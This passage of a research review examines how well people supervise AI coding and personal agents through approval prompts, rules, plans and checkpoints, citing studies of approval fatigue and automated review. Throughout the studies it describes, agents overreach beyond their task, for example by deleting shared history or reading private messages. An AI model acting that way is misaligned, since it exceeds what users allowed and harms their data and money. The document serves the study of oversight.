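The left side measures how strongly the evidence suggests that the command is dangerous. A value of 1 means that the user would be equally likely to see this evidence whether the command was safe or dangerous, so it doesn't help them tell which it is. The right side is the threshold that the evidence has to exceed. The formula assigns no loss to correct decisions, so it leaves out the time spent reading.

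If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, the odds are 999 to 1 that a command is safe. Suppose refusing a safe command wastes one minute and approving a dangerous one wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. The threshold is then 999 × 1/600, or about 1.7. The table shows how the threshold changes with the size of the loss.

| Loss from approving a dangerous command | Threshold for refusing |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 100 |
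| 1 hour | 17 |
| 10 hours | 1.7 |
| 100 hours | 0.17 |

A threshold of 1.7 is low. When the evidence just reaches it, the probability of danger is still only about 1 in 600, so nearly every refusal at that point would be needless. Refusing is still worthwhile, because each refusal takes a minute and the rare correct one saves ten hours. If the possible loss is only 10 minutes, the user should approve unless the evidence of danger is overwhelming.

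When the loss exceeds about 17 hours, the threshold drops below 1, and the user should refuse unless something suggests that the command is safe. Users who don't read have no evidence either way, so the ratio on the left is 1. On these assumptions, approving without reading loses less time on average than refusing without reading when the loss is below about 17 hours, and more when it is above that. The estimate of one minute lost per refusal holds only for occasional refusals.

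Few users could work out such a threshold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply the theory to standards of evidence in science, point out that setting one properly requires knowing the base rate. An agent's user generally doesn't know it. In laboratory tasks, people do shift their thresholds when the base rate changes, but usually by less than they should. Part of the rare-target effect may be a reasonable shift of this kind, since a tenfold drop in the base rate raises the threshold tenfold. Giving up the search early is different, because the person never collects the evidence to which the threshold would apply.

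### Remedies that conflict

If habituation is the main problem, varying how prompts look should help. In the Android test, this produced a gain of 21 percentage points after three weeks. But a prompt that jiggles or turns red draws attention to the 999 harmless commands as much as to the dangerous one. If it gets users to read every prompt, they are back to spending 2.8 hours per dangerous prompt. A changing layout probably also slows reading, since users can't learn where to look.

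If rarity is the main problem, the mix of prompts has to change, because little else seems to work. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including pairing up searchers and forcing them to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets: mixing in bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback. It also produced more false alarms. An agent tool can change the mix more easily than an airport can, by not asking about harmless actions, as Codex does for those that stay inside its sandbox.

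However, cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. A tool that dropped half of them at random would slow habituation, but dangerous prompts would be just as rare among the rest. A filter that silently blocked most dangerous actions would make dangerous prompts even rarer, so the user would be more likely to miss them. The filter could still make the user safer overall, but the share of dangerous actions the user caught without it would overstate how much their review adds.

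If users skip prompts to save time, a tool should make them faster to check. A prompt such as "deletes 12 branches on the shared server" might take two seconds to judge instead of ten, which would cut the reading time per dangerous prompt from 2.8 hours to 33 minutes. Norman similarly recommends that dialogs prominently display both the action and its object, so that a person who is sure about the action still notices what it will affect.

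He considers undo even more important. If restoring a deleted branch took 10 minutes instead of 10 hours, the threshold for refusing would rise from 1.7 to 100, and approving without much thought would be close to the right policy. But an agent can't take back an email that someone has read, so a person or program has to check it before it is sent.

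## How often do users of AI agents approve actions they should refuse?

Users of Claude Code approve almost every prompt they see. Anthropic put the share at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. The company considers a rate that high a sign that many people are clicking by reflex, although it grants that most of the commands were probably safe. That concession makes the argument much weaker, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

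### What an approval rate leaves open

An approval rate limits the share of harmful actions that users could be catching only if harmful prompts are more common than refusals. If users refuse 3% of prompts and 10% are harmful, they can catch at most three in ten harmful actions. If 5% are harmful, they can catch at most six in ten, and if 3% or fewer are harmful, they could catch all of them. OpenAI's figures suggest that about 1% of prompts are harmful. At that rate, users who refuse 30 prompts in 1,000 could be stopping all 10 harmful actions and 20 harmless ones, or refusing 30 harmless actions and approving all 10 harmful ones.

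The second possibility is plausible, because people often stop an agent for reasons unrelated to danger. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason (65%) was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

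The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. The refusal rate more than halved between the two reports. Users may have become more careless, or newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Claude Code gained automated review in March, so the people still answering prompts in August may have been a different group. Anthropic doesn't explain how it drew either sample. Saved rules also distort the count.

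Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. But users who reject a plan usually just want it changed, and plans that need changes are probably far more common than harmful commands. The gap between 39% for plans and 3% for commands would exist even if users judged both perfectly.

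Besides refusing a prompt, users can also stop an agent by interrupting it. An Anthropic study of millions of interactions found that experienced users more often let the agent work without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often, according to Digital Watch's summary, *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic states in a separate engineering article that people pay less attention to each approval as they see more of them. The 93% approval rate it cites there can't establish this, but Anthropic later ran an experiment with prompts it knew to be dangerous.

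Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with its automated reviewer's decisions on the same commands.

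The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and automated review blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that automated review blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that automated review allowed. The other numbers in the table can be calculated from these.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
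| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only 5% of the commands that the model reviewer missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. If every command had needed approval from both, the testers would have added 6 refusals to the reviewer's 937. However, Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few that were hard to recognise could account for most of the 116 that the reviewer missed.

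Testers also refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat.

This decline is consistent with habituation, but it explains very little of the overall result. If the refusal rate had been 17% throughout, about 179 testers would have stopped the dangerous command instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Most of the approvals therefore need an explanation that applies from the start of a session. Some testers may have brought habits from earlier work with agents. Others may not have expected anything dangerous, understood the command, or cared what happened to a test environment.

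### Does the result carry over to real work?

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the experiment in the announcement that made automated review, the feature that performed better, the product's default. The experiment's design is a much bigger concern than chance, since with 1,053 testers the margin of error is only about two percentage points either way.

The testers were paid to finish coding tasks on projects that weren't their own. They had nothing to lose, so they had little reason to study each command, which is an extreme case of Herley's argument about security advice. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Having nothing at stake probably affected them more, in which case real users do better than 13.6%.

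It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands. Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers", while a chart caption that Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog calls them "paid developers". Neither description includes their experience with agents or the command line. A person who doesn't know that a command erases a disk will approve it however carefully they read it. Vance and colleagues used a quiz to rule this out in their Android experiment. Anthropic reports no such check, though it could have shown the testers the same commands afterwards and asked which ones were dangerous. The 13.6% figure therefore combines people who didn't read the command with people who read it but didn't recognize the danger. A less tiring prompt would help only the first group, while a clearer explanation would mostly help the second.

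Using only one dangerous command per tester was sensible, because danger is rare in real work and anyone who had noticed one planted command would have watched for the next. However, this means the decline from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been less careful to begin with, since people who approve without reading get through more prompts in an hour. Some of the decline is probably real, since Vance and colleagues saw caution fall within the same group of students, but how much is uncertain.

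Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so nobody can tell how well they distinguished harmless commands from dangerous ones. A rough substitute is the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts of all kinds, which is about 3%. If the testers refused harmless commands equally often, they were four to five times as likely to refuse a dangerous one, so at least some of them were reading the prompts. After 50 prompts, they refused 5% of dangerous commands, which would be barely above the rate for harmless ones.

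These problems make 13.6% a poor estimate of what users catch in their own work, but they cast much less doubt on the finding that the reviewer catches more than users do. Even if real users caught clearly dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would catch 54%, still far below the reviewer's 89%.

The margin could be smaller for overreach that looks reasonable. Anthropic's reviewer caught 83% of real overreach in the company's March test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, has not agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Yan cites an outside benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went too far when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.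 Users who read the prompt should have an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. The 1,053-tester experiment couldn't measure that advantage, because the testers were working on someone else's task and the dangerous command replaced whatever the agent had really proposed.

Circumstances can change how much agent overreach people catch. In Yan's experiment, people without professional software backgrounds stopped about 60% of overreach when they approved actions one at a time, though overreach was probably far more common in the experiment than in real work.

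Willison accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that automated review would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The comparison with human testers needs independent confirmation just as much.

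Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of sessions with automated review. Flagged sessions aren't typical, so neither figure is a rate for everyday use. Some of the actions in the manual sessions may also have run under a saved rule, without showing the user a prompt.

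Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This is consistent with the experiment, because an engineer deliberately checking one change to a live database is in a very different position from a tester clicking through a fiftieth prompt.

### What developers say they do

Two university-led surveys from 2026 asked developers about their own habits. Neither involved Anthropic, although most of Wu and colleagues' respondents used Claude Code.

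Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review. Some 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Some developers often approve many types of action without close review, while more than a third report doing so often for none. If each developer's answers for the seven types were unrelated, about 81% would have reported at least one, even at the lowest rate of 21% per type. The actual figure was 64%. Similarly, differences between developers accounted for 28% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2%. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy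 also tended to look less closely at the requests they did receive, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards.

Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% versus 67%). This gap could easily be due to chance, and the sample is too small to rule out a moderate difference in either direction.

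Wu and colleagues suggest that approving an action differs from reviewing code. A code reviewer can reread a finished text, while someone approving an action has to predict, often in the middle of other work, the effects of something that hasn't happened yet and may leave no trace in the code. Developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what changed in each file, less often approved four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. The researchers think diffs may help by giving people something concrete to check. However, this result came from testing 76 combinations of review practice and action type, only six of which were statistically significant, so it needs further research before anyone relies on it.

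Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The survey can't determine the direction of cause. Careless approval may have led to some of the incidents, and people who tend to tick more boxes in surveys would produce the same pattern. The group reporting no awareness was also small, at 46 people. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that telling users about past accidents will be enough to make them read approval prompts.

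This is a problem because approval is the safeguard developers use most. In the same survey, 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, while only 20% said they logged or audited their agents' actions. A developer who approves an action without looking and keeps no log may never find out that something went wrong.

### Who reads, and when they stop

Salerno and colleagues asked users directly how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered this part of the survey, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. About a third said they check the file named in the request, and a quarter focus on the command or title.

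A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. In interviews, one practitioner said they were quite concerned about permissions at first, but "I stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another felt that reading the requests defeated the purpose of using an agent if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. The first example sounds like habituation, or perhaps reasonable trust in an agent that had kept asking for harmless things. The other two are closer to Herley's account of people saving time. One interviewee, however, had become more careful after reading "horror stories" about agents.

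Most respondents said they adjust their scrutiny to the risk. They reported looking more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). If they behave as they describe, they focus on roughly the right requests, and a high overall approval rate would be less worrying. They could still approve overreach that looks routine, as in the branch-deletion case.

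### How far to believe them

Both surveys measure what people believe, or are willing to say, about their own behaviour. Answers were not fully consistent even within Salerno and colleagues' survey, where 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully but 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. Felt and colleagues found that Android users' accounts of their own caution were no more reliable.

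People have more reason to exaggerate their care than their carelessness, so it makes sense to treat the 47.7% who say they read carefully as closer to a maximum and the 20.6% who admit to approving by default as closer to a minimum. Salerno and colleagues likewise think that more than a third have probably become less careful. Attention can also fade without a person noticing, which a questionnaire can't detect.

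The choice of respondents may also affect the results. Both surveys relied on volunteers. Wu and colleagues also discarded 251 responses because people had finished too quickly. These were about two thirds of the responses from their social media and referral channel that had passed the earlier checks. The exclusion was reasonable, since online surveys attract many bots and careless respondents. But people who rush through a survey may also rush through approval prompts, so the remaining sample could look more careful than developers in general.

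Even if users accurately report that they approve actions without close review, those approvals aren't necessarily mistakes. Wu and colleagues note that the habit can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk. Running a project's tests for the hundredth time needs less scrutiny than changing a production database. The surveys can show which kinds of action people approve without close review, what they say makes them stop reading, and whether the same people are careful about other things. But nobody checked the actions respondents had approved, so the surveys can't show how many were harmful.

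The surveys are hard to reconcile with the experiment. If nearly half of developers read every request carefully and understood it, developers as a group should catch nearly half of clearly dangerous commands, far more than the experiment's 13.6%. Some respondents probably overstate their care, and Anthropic's testers probably cared less than people working on their own code. Some people in both groups may read a command and fail to recognise the danger. Separating these explanations would require an experiment on developers who had agreed to it in advance. It would plant harmless stand-ins for dangerous commands in their ordinary work, then test whether they could recognise the danger.

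### Actions that people say they would never allow

Many practitioners would refuse some kinds of access without weighing the particular request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never give it access to email and other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant administrator access (`sudo`, on many systems). Only 23.4% rule out deletion, presumably because so much ordinary work involves deleting something, but 69.2% are less willing to approve it.

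A fixed limit should be easier to keep to than a general intention to be careful, since the user only has to recognise one thing. How well this works depends on what the prompt shows. The word `sudo` usually appears in the command, where even a user who is skimming might notice it. Access to secrets is harder to spot, because a script with a harmless name can open a file of passwords without this appearing in the prompt. Claude Code's manual mode also lets the agent read files without asking, so a user who would never agree to share a password file might not get a prompt about it.

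## Do people decide better when they approve a plan or set rules in advance?

A user who never wants an agent to read a password file can set a standing rule against it, and the program will refuse matching requests even when no one is paying attention. Approving a plan before the agent starts, or checking a batch of steps at once, replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. If people approve carelessly because agents ask too often, each of these methods should help.

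The evidence so far is discouraging. People who could set rules in advance mostly used them to postpone the decision, and people shown a plan that couldn't work mostly trusted it. Well-placed checkpoints save time, but nobody has yet shown that they lead people to refuse more harmful actions.

### Rules that postpone the decision

Yan's experiment, run in August 2026 without company funding, compared three ways of supervising an agent. The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in software. Each followed a scripted assistant through a simulated day of sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for those tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

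One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand, letting 8 run and sending the other 10, including all the overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose whether to allow, ask first, or never allow each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. No choice was preselected. Five harmless actions fell outside the four categories and ran automatically.

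| | Every action | Only what the model escalated | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts about overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with its own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for the order and type of action, Yan estimates that it blocked 20 percentage points less than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap with the second group was 14.5 points, but was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the necessary actions.

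Participants used the rules to decide very little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133. "Never" rules blocked 31, and "allow" rules let 15 run. So participants had individually approved about nine in ten of the overreach actions that went through.

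Choosing "ask" was reasonable, because setting all four categories to "never" would have stopped every overreach action but also 6 of the 11 necessary ones, including the ride to the airport. A "never" rule for private information alone would have blocked no necessary actions, but participants couldn't know that when they set the rule, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask". When the assistant later asked to read their private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

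People with rules approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action, which is harder to explain. Some of the difference is selection, since anyone who had chosen "never" no longer saw the prompt, but selection can't account for most of it. When the assistant proposed posting publicly that the user was travelling, 31 of the 35 people with rules saw a prompt and 15 approved. Even if the other four would all have refused, the approval rate would be 43%, about twice the 21% in the group that saw every action. Perhaps people who have set rules feel that they have already dealt with the risk. The experiment can't test this, though participants in all three groups said they felt in control, including the group that blocked the least.

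The way people ended up in the rules group is also a problem. Yan assigned the first participants at random, then recruited more people for the rules group only. The result doesn't depend on these later recruits, because among the first 94 usable participants, people with rules still blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action. But only 16 of those 94 were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others, and an even random split would rarely produce such unequal groups. The analysis covers only completed sessions, so if more people quit when asked to set rules, those who stayed may have differed from the other groups in ways that random assignment would normally prevent.

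Even a decisive rule works only if the program recognises the actions it covers. Yan separately built a classifier that uses a language model to sort agents' tools into plain-language categories, and tested it on 120 hand-labelled tools. A simulated "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it shouldn't have. The experiment with participants used categories fixed in advance, so rules of this kind would probably protect people somewhat less in real use than they did in the study.

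### Fewer prompts, but no more refusals

The second group saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 concerned overreach. Its participants also knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 in the group that saw all 18, although the remaining prompts were probably harder. They still refused about 6 percentage points less of the overreach than the other group. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the result doesn't show that fewer prompts made people careless. It does count against the hope that people will start refusing overreach once a tool stops asking about harmless actions.

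This study isn't a strong test of approval fatigue, because nobody in it saw more than 18 prompts, while Anthropic's testers became much less careful after 50. It also isn't a strong test of whether people miss dangers because they are rare, since overreach was common in every group. In a long session where one action in a hundred is harmful, cutting prompts could help much more.

The second group's results also show what asking a person added to the model's review. If the program had blocked everything the model escalated, it would have stopped all 7 overreach actions, but also 3 necessary ones: moving a promotional email to the bin, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate itinerary. Asking the participants let most of those three through, but also nearly half of the overreach actions. These results come from one model's fixed set of decisions on 18 actions, so the model may not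 do as well elsewhere.

People could disagree about whether approving these actions was a mistake, because Yan counts an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, even if the user wouldn't object to it. The table shows how often participants approved each action when asked.

| Overreach action | Every action | Escalated only | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
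| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Almost nobody objected to the phone call, but that doesn't clearly show carelessness. Excluding the call raises the first group's refusal rate from 60% to 68%. Someone who reads an offer of $12 travel insurance and accepts it may also do so because they want the insurance.

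Some evidence suggests that not every approval was a considered change of mind. Before the simulated day began, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle examples like these. In the rules group, 56 prompts about overreach matched an example to which the same person had answered "never" a few minutes earlier, and participants approved 24 of them. They may have reconsidered once they saw the details, but a stated preference is weak protection if people override it that often.

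### Why these participants refused so much more than Anthropic's testers

People who approved every action in Yan's study stopped about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's 1,053 testers stopped 13.6% of commands meant to be clearly dangerous. If anything, Anthropic's testers should have stopped a larger share, because a destructive command is much more alarming than a lounge pass.

The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Yan's participants read "Permanently delete an old work timesheet", with the tool's technical name hidden behind an icon. Anthropic's testers had to work out what a shell command would do, and the company didn't report whether they could.

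The participants also had no task of their own waiting on the answer, and their instructions compared the job to supervising a new assistant. The testers were there to finish coding work, and approving was the quickest way to get on with it. Just before the simulated day, the participants had also answered questions about an assistant buying an extra, posting an update or opening financial accounts that the user "didn't ask" it to touch, so they had a good idea of what to look for.

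How often targets appear also matters. Someone who has refused the insurance is likely to look harder at the lounge pass, and 7 of the 18 actions were targets, so people had plenty of chances to learn. Each of Anthropic's testers saw only one planted command. Session length explains only a little of the difference, since even testers who met the dangerous command early refused it about 17% of the time, far below 60%.

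Yan's participants refused only about 6% of the necessary actions, so they were ten times as likely to refuse overreach as a necessary action. For Anthropic's testers, the best available estimate of that ratio is four or five. Yan's participants seem to have been better at telling the two kinds of action apart, not just readier to refuse everything, which fits the explanation that they understood what they were reading. The two studies differ in too many ways to say how much each difference contributed, and neither rate is a good forecast for someone using an agent at work. Together, the studies suggest that people can do much better than 13.6% under favourable conditions but still let through a lot of overreach.

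### Where to put a checkpoint

An agent can complete several steps and then ask whether the work so far is right, instead of asking about each action. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out in *When Should Users Check?* how to space these checks so that the whole task takes as little time as possible.

The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, such as booking a hotel and editing an image. When something had gone wrong, people nearly always dealt with it in the same order. They checked whether the result was right, went back through the steps to diagnose the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. More frequent checks interrupt the user more often but shorten the wait after an error, because the agent has less work to redo.

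Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. Let C be the time needed to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step while looking for an error, F the time to explain a fix, and R the time the agent takes to redo a step. V(i) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from step i. If these times are the same for every step, the expected time is:

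T(i, j) = C + P(no error by step j) × V(j) + the sum, for each step m from i+1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

Each checkpoint adds C to the total. If nothing has gone wrong, only the rest of the task remains. If the first error is at step m, the user inspects every step up to m and explains the fix, the agent redoes everything from m to j, and the task resumes from the last good step. V(i) is the smallest T(i, j) over all positions j of the next checkpoint, and V is zero once the user has verified the final step. A program can therefore find the best schedule by starting at the end of the task and working backwards.

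In an example task with two steps, each step has a 90% chance of being right. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 and redoing one takes 10. The time spent explaining a fix, F, can be left out because the user has to explain every fix under either schedule. With one step to go, the expected time is V = 10 + 0.1 × (3 + 10 + V), or 12.6 seconds. Checking after each step takes twice that, or 25.1 seconds, while checking only at the end takes 16.5, so the extra check isn't worthwhile. If redoing a step takes two minutes, however, two checks take 49.6 seconds and a single check at the end takes 53.2. The two schedules take the same time when redoing a step takes about 87 seconds.

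Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university, most of whom used language models every week. The participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The researchers planted an error early, midway or late in the task, but gave each person one run without an error so that they wouldn't always expect one.

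Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 seconds to 229 (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came when errors occurred early in the task, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% when errors occurred in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower when errors occurred late.

The number of checkpoints may matter more than their exact position. In simulations, Zhou and colleagues compared their calculated schedules with checkpoints placed at random. Too few or too many random checkpoints wasted time, but with the best number, random placement did almost as well as the calculated schedules. If so, people building agents would need only a rough idea of the right number.

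The study has a more serious gap as evidence about safety. It compared several checks with one, not with approving every action, and it measured how long people took, not how often they stopped something harmful. The study's model also assumes that a user who checks will notice an error, but people failed to identify one in 5 of the 40 runs in the preliminary study. Participants in the main test spent 38% less time on each confirmation when they only had to consider the latest steps, so smaller batches probably make checking easier, but it is unknown whether they make it more accurate.

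The formula also treats every error as one the agent can fix by redoing the step. The recommended number of checks falls as agents become more reliable. In a simulated 16-step task where each step had a 99% chance of being right, the best schedule had only one check, at the end. This makes sense for a badly cropped photo, but not for an email to the wrong person, which will already have been sent. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is, but someone still has to decide which actions count as high-stakes.

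### Approving a plan that can't work

A plan lets people object before the agent has done anything, when changing course is easiest. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, so they clearly engage with them. It is harder to tell whether they can spot a flawed plan that looks fine.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 online participants to work with an agent on six everyday tasks. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each step into one action in a simulated environment. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result.

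Three of the six plans were flawed. Only 3% to 27% of participants judged these correctly, depending on the task and group, compared with 75% to 97% for the three sound plans. Averaged over all six tasks, participants were right about half the time, the same as if they had trusted every plan without reading it. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve their judgement.

Some of that trust was more reasonable than it looks, because He and colleagues counted any plan below their top quality rating as flawed, and some of those plans still worked.

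| Task with a flawed plan | Correct result with no user involvement | Participants who judged the plan correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 11–27% |
| Repaying a credit card | 78% | 11–21% |
| Booking a television repair | 44% | 3–10% |

The credit card plan usually worked as the people who trusted it expected. The currency task is a much cleaner test because the agent always missed one of the two exchanges the user wanted when it followed the plan. The plan put both exchanges in a single step, but the agent could take only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, yet at least 73% of participants in every group misjudged the plan. Only 10% to 13% of those who could edit the plan got both exchanges done correctly. None of those who couldn't edit it did, even when they approved each action separately.

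Editing also lowered the average quality of the plans. Of the 121 people who could change plans, 104 changed at least one. The currency plan improved slightly, but all three sound plans got worse. So a high rate of edits or rejections doesn't show that people are finding the real problems.

Even a sound plan can't prevent mistakes that the agent makes later. For a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The trip came out right 3% to 6% of the time when participants didn't supervise the individual steps, and still only 22% to 23% of the time when they approved or corrected each action. This was the only task in which supervising the steps reliably helped.

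The plans came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and much weaker model than those in current agents, and the worst flaw had more to do with the required format than with danger. Newer models write better plans, but their remaining errors may not be easier to see, because a plan with one subtle mistake arouses less suspicion than a plan with several obvious ones. The participants were also paid volunteers handling someone else's money and travel. People planning their own trips would probably notice sooner that the hotel was in the wrong city, but they might do no better with the currency exchange, where they would need to know how the agent carried out its steps.

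### Letting earlier answers decide later ones

A tool can also learn rules from what people have already approved, so they don't have to write any. Android does a crude version of this. It asks the first time an app wants something sensitive, such as the phone's location, and applies the same answer to that app's later requests.

But the later requests can come in very different circumstances. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week, then showed them moments when an app had used protected data. In one logged case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks while the phone's owner was playing solitaire. Participants would have liked to block more than a third of the requests. Their answers depended on how private the data seemed and on whether they could see why the app needed it.

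Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) followed 131 Android users for about a month to find out how often a user's first answer to a permission request fits later requests (*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*). Apps made a sensitive request about once every six seconds, too often to ask about each one, so the researchers used a daily phone prompt to ask users whether they would have allowed one recent request.

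Reusing the first answer matched the median participant's later answers about 85% of the time, but it worked less well for people who decided case by case. Just over half of the participants allowed or refused nearly everything, and their first answer matched later ones 93% of the time. The figure was 64% for the others, whose answers varied with the situation, for example according to whether the app was visible on the screen.

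A statistical model did better, using other users' answers, the person's own first answers, and details such as which app was on the screen. After 12 prompts, about as many as Android's own method would have needed, it correctly predicted 96.8% of the later answers. *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* describes a working version built into Android.

The participants wanted to refuse 60% of the requests, far more than users of agents do. But their answers had no effect on the phone, so refusing caused them no inconvenience. A user who refuses an agent's request may have to wait or explain what to do instead, so predictions based on the participants' answers could be stricter than people want once something stops working.

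Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who are not the team behind the developer survey, tried something similar for agents in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with various tools. Participants answered yes or no, and chose whether to make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. On average, they chose a permanent answer in fewer than half of the cases, which resembles the preference for "ask" in Yan's study.

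The researchers trained their predictor only on the permanent answers. It combined a language model, which used the person's earlier decisions, with a method that finds other people who answered similarly. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Limiting it to very high-confidence predictions raised its accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered just 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user.

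As a baseline, a program that always said yes would have been right 69% of the time, because people said yes in 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions. The predictor did slightly worse (66.9%) when it had no history for a person, and became useful only after seeing some of that person's decisions. Even with the full history, it would have shared about 15% of the data that people had said never to share, a mistake that an assistant handling hundreds of requests would make regularly.

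Even a perfectly accurate predictor of people's answers would reproduce their mistakes, and people often answer badly. Wu and colleagues included some requests for data that the task didn't need. Participants shared this data 78.2% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly judged it unnecessary. A predictor trained on those answers would also share the data. Likewise, a perfect predictor of the people who approved every action in Yan's study would spare them all 18 prompts but still let through 40% of the overreach.

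## Is it safer to approve every step or to watch and step in?

Approving steps, approving plans and setting "ask" rules are all forms of management by consent. In the alternative, management by exception, the user lets the agent run and steps in when something looks wrong. Researchers studied both in aviation long before coding agents existed.

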